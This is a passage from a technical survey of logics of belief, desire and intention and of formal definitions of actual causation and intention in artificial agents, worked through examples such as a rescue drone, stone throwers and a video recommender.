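Each world in their logic is a tree with one past and a future that branches wherever the agent has a choice. If a drone can fly to either of two waypoints, the tree forks. If the drone does not know whether there is a storm, it considers two trees possible, one with the storm and one without. The logic thus separates the agent's choices from what the environment determines, much as a decision tree separates decision nodes from chance nodes.

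For every tree the agent believes possible, there must be a goal tree that can be made by cutting branches off it, and for every goal tree, there must be an intention tree made in the same way. A drone might believe that it can fly by either waypoint or stay on the ground, want only the futures in which it flies, and commit to those that pass the planned waypoint. An agent can therefore intend to take an option only if it also wants to have that option and believes it is open.

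Under further axioms, an agent that intends a simple action now will attempt it, though success depends on the environment. Meyer and colleagues find this rather strict, since an agent might sensibly wait. The axioms also require an agent to know what it intends and to drop every intention eventually, fulfilled or not.

The two logics differ on the patient who expects pain right up to the drilling. Under Cohen and Levesque's simplified definition, she intends the pain. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, she need not. The filling hurts in every tree she believes possible, and also in the goal and intention trees cut from these. But she may have other goal and intention trees that are not cut from any tree she believes possible. If the filling is painless in one of these intention trees, she does not intend the pain, however firmly she believes it will occur.

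This verdict is right, but the model gives it only because it includes a future that the patient thinks cannot happen. The constraints don't determine when to include such a future, and a modeller who leaves it out gets the opposite verdict. So the logic can represent the difference between an aim and a side effect, but it doesn't explain that difference.

It also doesn't help with strictly logical consequences. Singh gives the example of someone who intends to have an operation that, by stipulation, entails a day in hospital. In a possible-worlds logic, that person also intends the day in hospital. Rao and Georgeff's agents even intend every logical truth, which is the problem of logical omniscience again. Singh thinks designers can often accept this, because they may hold an artificial agent responsible for having worked out what its plans involve. The fault is more serious when the aim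 is to describe what an agent was trying to achieve.

### How stubborn should an agent be?

With intention as a separate attitude, Rao and Georgeff can describe different kinds of commitment by saying when an agent may let go of an intention:

- A **blindly committed** agent keeps it until it believes that it has succeeded.
- A **single-minded** agent keeps it until it believes that it has succeeded or no longer believes that success is possible.
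- An **open-minded** agent keeps it until it believes that it has succeeded or no longer has the outcome as a goal.

Suppose the drone is on its way when the controller reports storms at both waypoints. A single-minded drone gives up, but a blindly committed one does not. If instead the weather is fine but the mission no longer matters, a single-minded drone flies on, while an open-minded one can turn back. Agents can also combine strategies, and Rao and Georgeff suggest an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means it has chosen.

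In this logic, an agent that intends an outcome must also have the goal of making that outcome possible, and must believe that it is possible. A blindly committed agent that never drops the intention therefore never stops believing that it can succeed. A blindly committed drone that accepted the news about both storms would violate the axioms, so it could only carry on by refusing to believe the controller.

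Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded, and that it will succeed if its beliefs are always true. They concede that the proof doesn't use the axiom that intentions lead to attempts, so it also holds for an agent that does nothing intentionally. This is close to Singh's first objection to Cohen and Levesque. A better theorem covers a single-minded agent that only does what it intends and does not forget what it expected its actions to achieve, in a world without surprises.

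The branching future also helps with a puzzle that Drew McDermott posed in 1982. A rescuer intends to save a girl called Little Nell from mortal danger. Because he is confident in his plan, he believes that she will be safe, concludes that there is nothing left for him to do, and drops the intention. This reasoning takes some care to block in a logic with a single future. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, he believes only that there is a branch on which Nell is safe, and he knows that there may be others on which she is not. None of the three strategies lets him drop the intention because of that belief.

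### Ranked goals

Neither logic says much about how an agent should choose its intentions when its goals conflict. Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, give a procedure for this. The agent has a ranked list of goals, which may conflict with each other or be impossible. It starts with all the futures that are possible as far as it knows, and then goes down the list. At each goal, it keeps only the remaining futures in which that goal is satisfied. If there are none, because the goal is impossible or conflicts with those above it, the agent skips it and keeps the futures it had. It intends whatever is true in all the futures left at the end. (The printed formula requires this at every rank, which would leave only what follows from the top-ranked goal. Their own examples need the futures left at the end.)

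Khan applies this procedure to the rescue drone, which starts with two goals. The more important is to reach its destination, and the other is to visit the planned waypoint first. The table shows how the procedure determines the drone's intentions at the start, and again after it has taken off and the controller has warned it of the storm.

| Step | At the start | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
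| Possible futures | The drone may fly by either waypoint, or not arrive at all | The drone may fly by the clear waypoint, or not arrive at all |
| First goal: reach the destination | Keep the flights by either waypoint | Keep the flights by the clear waypoint |
| Second goal: visit the planned waypoint first | Keep the flights by the planned waypoint | No such flight is left, so skip this goal |
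| Intentions | Reach the destination by way of the planned waypoint | Reach the destination by way of the clear waypoint |

In the last cell of the table, the drone already intends to visit the clear waypoint, even though that visit was never on its list. It meets the definition of an intention because the visit happens in every remaining future. The controller has not yet made the request that would add the visit to the top of the list, but Khan names that request as the cause of the intention.

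The definition counts anything unavoidable as intended, including the dental patient's pain. Khan and Lespérance therefore pick out "primary" goals, which come from a single goal on the list that the agent has not skipped. An agent can have the primary goal of getting its teeth fixed, and know that this always hurts, without having pain as a primary goal.

An agent keeps a skipped goal on its list in case the goal becomes possible later. In Khan and Lespérance's main example, an agent's first priority is to be rich, its second is to get a PhD and its third is to be happy. It knows that a PhD is incompatible with both of the others, so at first it intends to be rich and happy. Then it goes bankrupt. Wealth is now impossible, so the agent intends to get the PhD, which ranks above happiness. It no longer intends to be happy, although it has not achieved happiness, has not found it impossible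 and never decided to give it up.

Khan and Lespérance admit that such intentions are less persistent than Bratman's. Their agent recalculates its intentions at every step and always chooses the best set, which Bratman said real agents have no time to do. In a later variant of the framework, the agent keeps its current intentions even when an opportunity arises to pursue a more important goal that conflicts with them.

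### Changing one's intentions

Researchers have also looked for general rules of intention revision, comparable to the AGM postulates for belief revision. Khan and Lespérance discuss a set by Célia da Costa Pereira and colleagues, which requires that an agent's intentions be jointly achievable and that no other achievable set be preferable. If a new desire fits with the current intentions, the agent adopts it. If the desire conflicts with an intention that matters at least as much, the agent keeps its current intentions. If the desire matters more than every intention it conflicts with, the agent adopts it and drops those intentions.

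These rules leave a gap when two goals matter equally. An earlier framework by Steven Shapiro and Gerhard Brewka allowed such ties, and Khan and Lespérance object that its agents could switch from one tied goal to the other after an event that had no bearing on either. They prevent this by ranking every goal strictly above or below every other. But an agent may have no preference between two options, like the two drones with equally good routes. Bratman's theory handles ties more naturally, since an agent can pick one option and stay with it.

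### Seeing to it that

The man who "intended" the sunrise passed the test because the logic represented only what followed his action. Logics of "seeing to it that" (STIT), which Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced in the 1980s, address this problem. In these logics, many futures are open at any moment, and each choice available to the agent rules some of them out. In one standard version, an agent sees to it that p if p is true in every future compatible with its choice but false in some other future that was open at that moment.

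The man does not see to it that the sun rises, because it rises whatever he does. A drone with a choice of waypoints sees to it that it avoids the storm by taking the clear route, if every future on that route avoids the storm and some future on the other route does not. Meyer and colleagues show how to add belief, desire and intention to a STIT logic, so that an agent can intend to see to something itself.

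This gives a better account of what it is to bring something about, but it doesn't solve the problem of side effects. If the filling is bound to hurt and the patient could have stayed at home, she sees to it that she is in pain by having it. We need something more to express that she didn't have the filling for the sake of the pain. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) bases this distinction on what the agent would have chosen if another action had also guaranteed the outcome.

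### From logics to programs

None of this explains how to build an agent. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) complained that theories and working systems had developed with little or no connection. Ten years later, in *ECASL*, Khan and Lespérance (2005) found that most theories still related an agent's attitudes to each other and to the world without explaining how the agent plans or commits to a plan.

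Khan and Lespérance's remedy is to add an explicit action of committing to a plan. In their example, an agent intends to open a safe but does not know the combination, and dialling a wrong one will make the safe explode. Another agent knows the combination and is willing to help. The first agent can commit to a plan of requesting the combination, waiting for the answer and then dialling it. The plan is acceptable because at each step the first agent either knows what to do next or knows that the other agent knows what to do and intends to do it. Khan and Lespérance prove that an agent that intends a goal, is able to achieve it, acts rationally and meets no interference will eventually succeed. Unlike the theorem that Singh criticised, this one depends on what the agent does.

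Running programs fall short of the logics in other ways. Khan and Lespérance point out in *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language (Extended Version)* that existing languages ignore an agent's other intentions when selecting a plan, for efficiency, so the new plan may conflict with something the agent is already doing. In Bratman's terms, such an agent's intentions give it problems to solve but do not rule out conflicting options.

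A logic called KARO is easier to turn into a program. It gives the agent an agenda, which lists the actions it has committed to, and operations for adding and removing them. An agent can only add an action if it knows that it can perform it and that the result is one of its goals, and it cannot remove the action while it still knows both. Whether the agent is committed therefore depends only on its present state, whereas Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals also depend on whether it gives up later. Meyer and colleagues report that the programming language GOAL corresponds almost exactly to Cohen and Levesque's logic, except that it cannot express persistence.

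Singh doubts that a logic can determine how long an agent should keep an intention. He thinks this depends on the drawbacks and benefits of its actions and the effort of reconsidering, so no purely qualitative rule is enough. This is a good objection to treating blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment as a complete list, though Rao and Georgeff don't claim that it is one. A programmer can still choose a rule for a particular agent, and anyone who knows the rule can use it to explain what the agent does.

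### Explaining an act by an earlier plan

Suppose the lecturer drives to Amsterdam although the train would be quicker. Last night, during a rail strike, she decided to drive. The strike ended this morning, but she had no reason to look at the timetable again and didn't. Her present beliefs and desires do not explain why she drives rather than taking the train, because she would like to arrive early and no longer has any view about the trains. She drives because she decided to last night, when she believed that no trains would run.

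To check an explanation of this kind, one has to ask whether the agent held the belief when it adopted the plan, and whether the plan was still in force just before the act. For a KARO agent, the second check means looking at its agenda. A record of how the plan came about also helps. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) offers a vocabulary for recording which beliefs supported an intention and which desire it was meant to fulfil.

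How much an earlier decision explains depends on how the agent handles commitment. Khan and Lespérance's original agent works out its intentions afresh from its ranked goals and its knowledge, so what it intended yesterday matters only if that intention changed its list of goals. In the lecturer's place, this agent would have taken the train on learning that the strike was over. Its current goals and knowledge are enough to explain what it does, and its intentions are a convenient summary of them. For an agent that sticks to its plans, the earlier decision is a separate fact, and an explanation that omits it may be incomplete or false.

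Even then, an agent who had a plan at the time may not have been acting on it. Davidson's climber might have decided at breakfast to let go of the rope at noon, and then been so unnerved by the thought that his hand slipped at exactly noon.

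## What caused the agent to act, and what did its action cause?

In Davidson's view, causation connects a reason to an action. If he was right, explaining a drone's flight by the drone's intentions requires a definition of "cause" as exact as those of "belief" and "intention".

This section is about actual causes, which are events that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. For example, "Thirty years of smoking gave David cancer" is a claim about one man, and it could be false even though the general law "Smoking causes lung cancer" is true.

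### Two stones and one bottle

The simplest definition of causation is the "but for" test that lawyers use: A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example to show where this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the test neither throw caused it to break, even though Suzy's stone shattered it.

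Philosophers use the term "preemption" for cases where one event produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. Preemption is probably common among artificial agents, because engineers give them backups. Suppose a controller orders a drone home a minute before its low battery would have made it turn back. The order causes the drone to turn back, even though the drone would have done so without it.

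### Structural causal models

In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair that starts with a structural causal model, which describes how the things in a story depend on each other. The model is a set of variables. Factors outside the model set the values of some, called exogenous variables, and equations give the value of each of the other variables in terms of others. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. Halpern considers only models without feedback loops, in which the context determines the value of everything else. To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a fixed value and then recompute whatever depends on it.

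A first model of the stones might have one variable for each throw and one for the bottle, which shatters if either person throws. This cannot be enough, because it treats Suzy and Billy exactly alike. The difference between them is that her stone hit the bottle and his did not. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for each hit:

- Suzy's stone hits if she throws.
- Billy's stone hits if he throws and Suzy's stone does not hit.
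- The bottle shatters if either stone hits.

Halpern's modified definition then has three conditions. X may be one variable or several, φ is the outcome, M is the model and u is the context. The symbol ⊨ means that what follows it is true in that model and context, and square brackets contain an intervention. X = x is an actual cause of φ if:

1. Both really happened: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
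2. There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables whose actual values are w, such that φ fails when X is changed to x′ and W is held at w: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] not φ.
3. No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

The second condition is the but-for test, except that the modeller may hold some of the other variables at their actual values. The third condition excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, the combination of dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

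To test whether Suzy's throw was a cause, we hold the variable for Billy's hit at its actual value, which is 0 because his stone did not hit the bottle (1 means a hit and 0 means no hit).

| Variable | What happened | Suzy does not throw | Suzy does not throw, and Billy's hit is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy throws | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy throws | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy's stone hits | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy's stone hits | 0 | 1 | 0 |
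| Bottle shatters | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the third column, which is the ordinary but-for test, the bottle still breaks. In the last column it does not break, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because if he doesn't throw, Suzy's stone still hits and the bottle still breaks, whichever variables are held at their actual values.

Sometimes more than one event is enough to produce an outcome, and none preempts the others. Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned it down. Changing only one of them would not prevent the fire, whatever else is held at its actual value, so neither is a cause by itself. The two together are a cause, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause by itself.

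### How much depends on the model

Halpern's modified definition is the third in a series. The first two let the modeller set other variables to values they never had, which led to odd verdicts. In one example, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead. The 2001 definition made A's loading of the gun a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. Halpern and Pearl fixed this in 2005, but under their new definition, when a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, the two votes against the winner become causes of the victory if a third candidate who gets no votes joins the ballot. The modified definition gives better answers in both cases.

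*Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (2019) criticises this practice of using textbook examples to guide each revision, and says that problems with preemption have survived the revisions. The modified definition gives the right answer for the stone-throwers, but only after someone has added variables that record whose stone hit the bottle, which comes close to supplying that answer. Halpern admits that no definition can be convincingly shown to be the right one, and aims to show only that this one is useful.

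The choice of variables can also change whether an action counts as a cause. Suppose an engineer flips a railway switch, so an approaching train takes the left-hand track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Most people would say that the flip did not cause the arrival. The definition gives the same answer if a single variable records which track the train takes, but not if there are separate variables for "on the left-hand track" and "on the right-hand track". The train was not on the right-hand track, so the modeller may freeze that variable at 0. If the engineer then leaves the switch alone, the train is on neither track and never arrives, which makes the flip a cause. Halpern avoids this result by ruling out possibilities that are less normal than what happened, such as the train being on neither track. This is sensible, but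 it means that someone also has to judge what is normal.

### Finding the cause in a history

Batusov and Soutchanski (2018), in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*, attribute such problems to the limited expressiveness of structural equations. A true-or-false variable may stand for an event, such as a throw, or for a lasting condition, such as being broken, and the model does not distinguish the two. It also represents an event and its absence in the same way, as two values of one variable. It has no built-in notion of time, and its language cannot express questions about "some block" or "every drone" without listing each block or drone.

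Their alternative uses the situation calculus, with a theory that specifies when each action is possible and what it changes. Given a history and an effect that came about during it, the method works backwards:

1. Find the action that turned the effect from false to true, after which it stayed true until the end of the history. This action is the direct cause.
2. Work out what had to be true just before that action for it to be possible and to have this effect.
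3. Treat that condition as a new effect, and look for its cause in the earlier part of the history. Continue until the condition is one that held from the start.

The actions found in this way form a causal chain. Batusov and Soutchanski call them achievement causes because each helped bring about the effect.

They test the method on two stories. In one, an assassin poisons a victim's coffee, and the victim drinks it and dies. If the assassin had not poisoned it, a backup would have. The victim dies if either the assassin or the backup acts, and the backup acts only if the assassin does not. The structural equations for this story have the same form as those for the railway switch story. Yet it seems clear that the assassin caused the death and that the engineer did not cause the arrival.

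Tracing each outcome back through its causes separates the two cases. The victim died from drinking the coffee, which was fatal because it contained poison, and the assassin put the poison there. The backup did nothing and is not part of this causal history. The train arrived because it had passed the second junction. It could pass the second junction because it was on one of the two tracks, and it was on one of them because it had passed the first junction. The first junction could put it on one of the tracks only if the switch was either flipped or not flipped. That is always true and needs no cause, so the chain stops without reaching the engineer.

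If someone asks instead why the train was on the left-hand track, the same theory does include the flip in the chain. This fits with how contrastive questions work, because asking why the train arrived is different from asking why it took that track, and only the answer to the second question should mention the engineer.

The two approaches are closer than the criticism suggests. Batusov and Soutchanski translate structural models into the situation calculus, where each "action" computes the value of one variable. They prove that an event is a cause by itself under Halpern's modified definition exactly when it appears in the causal chain for every order in which the values could be computed, and part of a cause exactly when it appears for at least one order. In the forest fire where either the match or the lightning was enough, each is part of a cause because it is in the chain when it comes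 first. They also write that the modified definition does not make the flip a cause in a model with a separate variable for each track, but Halpern's own calculation does make it a cause unless one adds the appeal to normality.

The main advantage of the action-based method is that it uses the order of events, which people usually know and which structural models leave out unless the modeller adds it. The modeller still has to decide what the actions are and when each is possible, but a programmer who builds an agent often has to write down much of this anyway.

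### Bringing back the but-for test

The chain of achievement causes involves no counterfactuals. In *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, Liu and Belle (2025) try to define causes in a history with a version of the but-for test. They remove an opening stretch of the history and run what remains, skipping any action that has become impossible. The cause is the shortest opening stretch whose removal prevents the effect, provided the effect holds from the end of that stretch onwards.

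In their example, a robot picks up a fragile object, drops it, and then picks up another object. The definition correctly includes only the first two actions in the cause of the breakage. But it can only exclude actions at the end of a sequence. If the robot had picked up the other object first, the definition would have included that action in the cause, although it had nothing to do with the breakage.

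Preemption is again the hard case. Suppose the robot drops the fragile object and breaks it, then picks up a sturdy one, makes it brittle by rapid cooling and drops that too. Batusov and Soutchanski's method identifies the first pickup and the first drop as the causes of something being broken. Liu and Belle's definition adds the second pickup, because unless that is removed as well, the rest of the history still ends with something broken. Liu and Belle concede that this seems counterintuitive and do not claim that their account is better overall. But their definition is much simpler, and they prove that it includes every action in the other method's achievement chain. That chain seems better for explaining a particular act, because a list of causes that includes irrelevant actions can mislead.

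### What an agent knows can have causes

Khan and Lespérance (2021), in *Knowing Why*, extend the method from physical effects, such as a broken bottle, to effects on what an agent knows. In their example, a thief goes to a bank, waits in the queue, peeks at a customer's PIN, leaves the queue, steals the card, drinks a complimentary coffee and withdraws $500. Peeking is the direct cause of the thief's knowing the PIN at the end. Going to the bank is also a cause, because the thief could peek only there.

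The causes of having the $500 are going to the bank, peeking, stealing the card and withdrawing the money. The queueing and the coffee are not causes. Peeking changed nothing physical, but the theory makes knowing the PIN a condition for withdrawing money, so working backwards from the withdrawal leads to peeking, which produced that knowledge. Knowing the PIN is a mental state, but it can be part of the causal explanation because the theory specifies which actions it makes possible.

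An agent may also not know what caused an outcome that it brought about itself. In another example, a robot drops a block, cools it rapidly, cools a second block, then picks up the first and drops it again. The first block ends up broken. If it was sturdy at the start, the second drop broke it. Cooling the first block was also a cause, because it made the block brittle, and so was the pickup, because it let the robot drop the block again. The first drop was a cause too, because it emptied the robot's hand for the pickup. If the block was fragile at the start, the first drop broke it and none of the later actions were causes.

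The robot remembers everything it did but does not know whether the block was fragile. It knows that the first drop was a cause and that cooling the second block was not, but it is unsure about the other three actions. In this example the fragile blocks are the glass ones, so once the robot checks that the block isn't made of glass, it knows all the causes. An agent with a perfect memory and a correct theory may therefore still need to observe the world to explain what happened.

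### The drone's flight to the clear waypoint

Khan's account also covers the causes of intentions. *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Rostamigiv and Khan, 2023) gives the same account in plainer words. By this definition, an action explains an outcome if it caused the outcome, or if it caused the intention behind another action that explains the outcome.

The history of the rescue drone has seven actions: the take-off, the controller's two messages to the drone, the drone's two flights, and a warning and a request that the controller sends to a second drone.

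The direct cause of the drone's visit to the clear waypoint is its flight there. It had to be in the air to fly, so by the definition its take-off is an indirect cause. The chain of causes ends there and includes neither of the controller's messages, because the drone already knew that there was no storm at the waypoint and could have flown there without them.

The explanation can go further only by considering the drone's intention in flying to the waypoint, which was to visit it. Khan treats that intention as an effect, looks for the action that caused it, and identifies the controller's request, which therefore explains the visit. Rostamigiv and Khan call the request the only cause of the intention, so the messages to the second drone are not among its causes. The analysis can continue in the same way to the intention behind the controller's request and the cause of that intention.

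The drone's intention is inferred from its flight by a goal-recognition module, which is separate from the causal analysis and which Khan and Rostamigiv treat as a black box. In the formal proof, they add the statement that the drone flew there with this intention as an assumption. An explanation of this kind is only as good as the module's answer, and inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour is a large problem in its own right.

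The method finds what caused the drone to have the intention, but it doesn't show that the intention caused the flight. In the drone's theory, whether it can fly somewhere depends on where it is, whether it is in the air, whether there is a route and whether it knows of a storm there, but not on its intentions. So the drone's intention is missing from the causal chain, unlike the thief's knowledge of the PIN. Davidson's worry about a man who has a reason and acts, but not for that reason, therefore applies fully, because the module has to identify which intention the drone acted on and the theory offers no way to check.

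For a programmed agent such as the drone, a natural remedy is for the programmer to write the intention to visit a place into the theory as a further condition for flying there. Whatever caused the intention would then appear in the ordinary chain of causes, and no recognition module would be needed. This is legitimate only if the software really does prevent the drone from flying to places it doesn't intend to visit.

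### Was it the warning or the request?

Khan's answer also conflicts with the definition it is meant to illustrate. A direct cause has to turn the effect from false to true. Under the ranked-goals definition of intention, the drone already intended to visit the clear waypoint once it had the warning, so the warning directly caused the intention, not the request.

The request can be defended as the cause if the effect to be explained is only that the visit was on the drone's list of goals. The warning meant that the drone had to make the visit to reach its destination, but only the request put the visit on the list. Being on the list is arguably closer to what people mean by an intention than being unavoidable is.

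The structural approach treats the case differently. Suppose the drone still means to reach its destination. With only the warning, it would have gone by the clear waypoint because it had no other route. With only the request, it would have gone there because it adopts every request as its most important goal. With neither message, it would have flown by the planned waypoint. Either message is therefore enough to send the drone to the clear waypoint, just as either a match or lightning was enough to start the forest fire. Neither message is a but-for cause, but under Halpern's modified definition the two together are a cause and each is part of it.

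Even this verdict depends on the choice of variables. Suppose the modeller adds a variable for "the request arrived and there had been no warning", and has the visit occur if either the warning or this new variable is 1. Since there was a warning, the new variable is 0, and the modeller may hold it at that value. Removing the warning then prevents the visit, so the warning becomes the only cause. A variable for "the warning arrived and there was no request" would make the request the only cause in the same way. The equations alone give no reason to prefer either choice.

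The action-based method names the warning as the cause because it arrived before the request. The drone's route was already settled when the request arrived, which seems a good reason to prefer the warning. If the controller had sent the request first, the method would name the request instead. In either case, someone who asks why the drone gave up the planned waypoint should hear about the warning, because it gave the drone the knowledge that ruled that waypoint out.

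### When nobody knows how an action turned out

The drone's actions always have the same result in the same circumstances. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) drops this assumption. The agent chooses an action, the environment determines its outcome, and a record of the agent's actions may not include the outcomes.

In their example, a robot sends a message from a safe location and then moves through two risky locations to a safe one. Entering a risky location may make it vulnerable to interference. Afterwards it is vulnerable, but nobody knows whether both risky moves went badly, only the first did, or only the second did.

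An action is a certain cause of an outcome if it was a cause in every version of events that ends with that outcome, and a possible cause if it was a cause in at least one. The move into the first risky location is a certain cause, because it either made the robot vulnerable directly or brought it to the place where it made the second risky move, which did. The second risky move is only a possible cause. Sending the message and making the final move are not causes in any version.

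An investigator with an incomplete log could use this distinction to separate what the log proves from what is only consistent with it. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had to check every possible version of events, and the number of versions grows exponentially with the number of uncertain actions. Khan and colleagues show how to work back from the end of the history instead, shortening the question one action at a time. They still assume that somebody observed the effect and that actions happen one after another. In *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance study causes in models where several agents can act at once, as drones on a shared mission would.

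### What the method requires

Finding causes by working backwards requires a theory that lists every condition for each action and everything the action changes. Batusov and Soutchanski assume that this list is complete. If the drone's theory left out the rule against flying into a known storm, the warning would have no effect on its intentions and could not explain them. The method also requires a history of the actions. Rostamigiv and Khan note that their version works only if everyone can observe the actions, their order is known and their results are fixed. For a rescue drone with explicit goals, a log of messages and flights might come close to meeting these requirements. But for a system that learned its behaviour from data, nobody has written down the conditions under which it acts.

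Only actions can be causes in this framework, because only actions change anything. The agent's belief that there was a storm is therefore not a cause of the detour, though the warning that produced the belief can be. This resembles Davidson's reply that there is usually a closely related event that can serve as the cause. In a structural model, a belief can be a variable and therefore a cause, which makes these models more convenient for asking what an agent would have done if it had believed something else.

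The method also finds only the causes that brought an effect about. Batusov and Soutchanski describe another kind, maintenance causes, which protect an effect that already exists, as when someone deals with a threat before it does any damage. Rostamigiv and Khan leave these out. The method also can't find a cause for a condition that held from the beginning. Before the first action in its history, the drone already intended to reach its destination. That intention helps explain why it flew on by the other route instead of landing to wait out the storm, but nothing in the history explains where the intention came from.

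## How can a causal model show which outcomes an agent intended?

The dentist's patient, who was a problem for the logics of intention, knows that her filling will hurt but does not go in order to be hurt. One way to separate the outcome she intends from the one she only expects is to ask, for each, whether she would still go if staying at home also produced it. Suppose a repaired tooth is worth 10 to her and the pain is worth −3, so that going is worth 7 and staying at home is worth 0. If staying at home would also repair the tooth, it would be worth 10, and she would have no reason to go. If staying at home would hurt as much as the filling, it would be worth −3, and she would still go. So she intended the repair but not the pain.

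Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues turn this idea into a definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Informally, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good as the chosen one, had that outcome been guaranteed under it. "Intention" here means the outcome an agent chooses an action to bring about, not a commitment. Applying the definition requires a model of what the agent's choices cause and what the agent gains from them.

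### Causal influence models

A causal influence model is a structural causal model with a decision variable, which the agent sets, and utility variables, whose sum the agent tries to maximize. The other variables are called chance variables. Every variable except the decision has an equation, and arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe before it chooses. The exogenous variables have a probability distribution, and a "setting" gives each of them a value. A policy specifies the agent's action for each possible observation. The policy and the setting together determine the value of every variable, so a policy's expected utility is its total utility averaged over the settings, weighted by their probabilities.

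Ward and colleagues use the example of a program that recommends videos. Each user prefers either comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the program observes which. It can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user watches if the video matches their preference or is addictive. The program's reward is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Showing each user what they prefer and always showing addictive videos both give the maximum average reward of 1. Always showing comedy gives an average reward of 0.5.

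A causal model can describe the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be, and intention depends on the agent's beliefs. In a story from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In a model of the world as it is, his driving causes his uncle's death, but in his own model the pedestrian is a stranger whose death does not benefit him, so he did not intend this death.

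### Affecting a variable and bringing about an outcome

Ward's definition repairs an earlier one, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, built on Halpern's account of actual causes. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility, and they compare its action with a "reference set" of alternatives that the modeller chooses. An agent intends to affect some variables by an action if those variables belong to a set that meets two conditions:

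- If the variables in the set kept the values that the action would give them, some alternative in the reference set would be at least as good as the action.
- No smaller part of the set has this property.

In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Ignoring the risk of prison, Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would also be worth 100, so Louis intends to affect whether Rufus lives. Doing nothing would be just as good if both deaths were fixed, but fixing Rufus's is enough, so the second condition excludes Sibella's death from what Louis intends to affect.

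Now suppose that each death is worth 50 to Louis. If only one death is guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 50 and the bomb is still better, at 100. Doing nothing is as good as the bomb only if both deaths are guaranteed. Louis therefore intends to affect both, which is why the definition has to apply to sets of variables.

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. For example, a surgeon operates on a patient who would otherwise die of cancer, and the patient dies in surgery. The surgeon meant to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition of intending a particular outcome. The agent must intend to affect the variable, consider the outcome possible, and consider no other possible value of that variable better.

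Requiring an intended outcome to be the best one causes problems. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves find it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the $5,000,000 jackpot, and suggest "hopes" instead. Ward and colleagues find two worse faults. Suppose some users fall asleep with the app running, which earns the program more than ordinary viewing does, and the program's choice of videos does not affect how likely this is. Falling asleep is then the best outcome. The 2018 definition therefore implies that the program intends users to fall asleep, though it cannot influence this, and does not intend other users to watch, though that is why it shows them addictive videos.

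### Guaranteeing an outcome in some settings only

Ward and colleagues avoid both faults by asking about the value a variable takes in a particular setting. Suppose an agent follows policy π, and we want to know whether it intentionally caused the values that the variables O took in setting e. It did if we can find a set of variables Y that includes O, a set of settings for each variable in Y, and an alternative policy π̂ from the reference set, such that:

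E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU with Y fixed as under π, in the chosen settings]

The left-hand side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy. The right-hand side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if, in the chosen settings only, the variables in Y took the values that π would have given them. The settings chosen for each variable in O must include e. Y and the sets of chosen settings must also be minimal, meaning that removing any variable from Y, or any setting from its set, would make the inequality false.

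The table applies this to a program that always shows addictive videos. The alternative is to always show comedy.

| Policy | User prefers comedy | User prefers drama | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always addictive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always comedy, but users who prefer drama are sure to watch | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Always showing comedy would be worse than the program's actual policy, but it would be just as good if drama lovers were guaranteed to watch. So the program intended drama lovers to watch. Comparing its policy with always showing drama shows that it also intended comedy lovers to watch.

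Requiring Y to be minimal excludes side effects. Suppose addictive videos also drain the user's battery. Guaranteeing that the battery drains does not change what the program earns, so the inequality still holds when we drop the battery from Y. Requiring the settings to be minimal excludes cases where the outcome did not depend on the program's choice. A sleeping user counts as watching no matter what the program shows, so guaranteeing that they watch adds nothing, and we can drop that setting. The program therefore intends users to watch when its choice makes them watch, but not when they have fallen asleep.

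The definition also identifies the surgeon's intention correctly. Suppose the operation has a 10% chance of saving the patient, survival is worth 1, and the patient will certainly die without it. Operating is then worth 0.1 and not operating is worth 0. If death were guaranteed in the settings where the operation fails, not operating would still be worth 0. If survival were guaranteed in the settings where the operation succeeds, not operating would be worth 0.1, as much as operating. The surgeon therefore intends survival and not death, however small the chance of survival.

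### Which alternatives and which variables?

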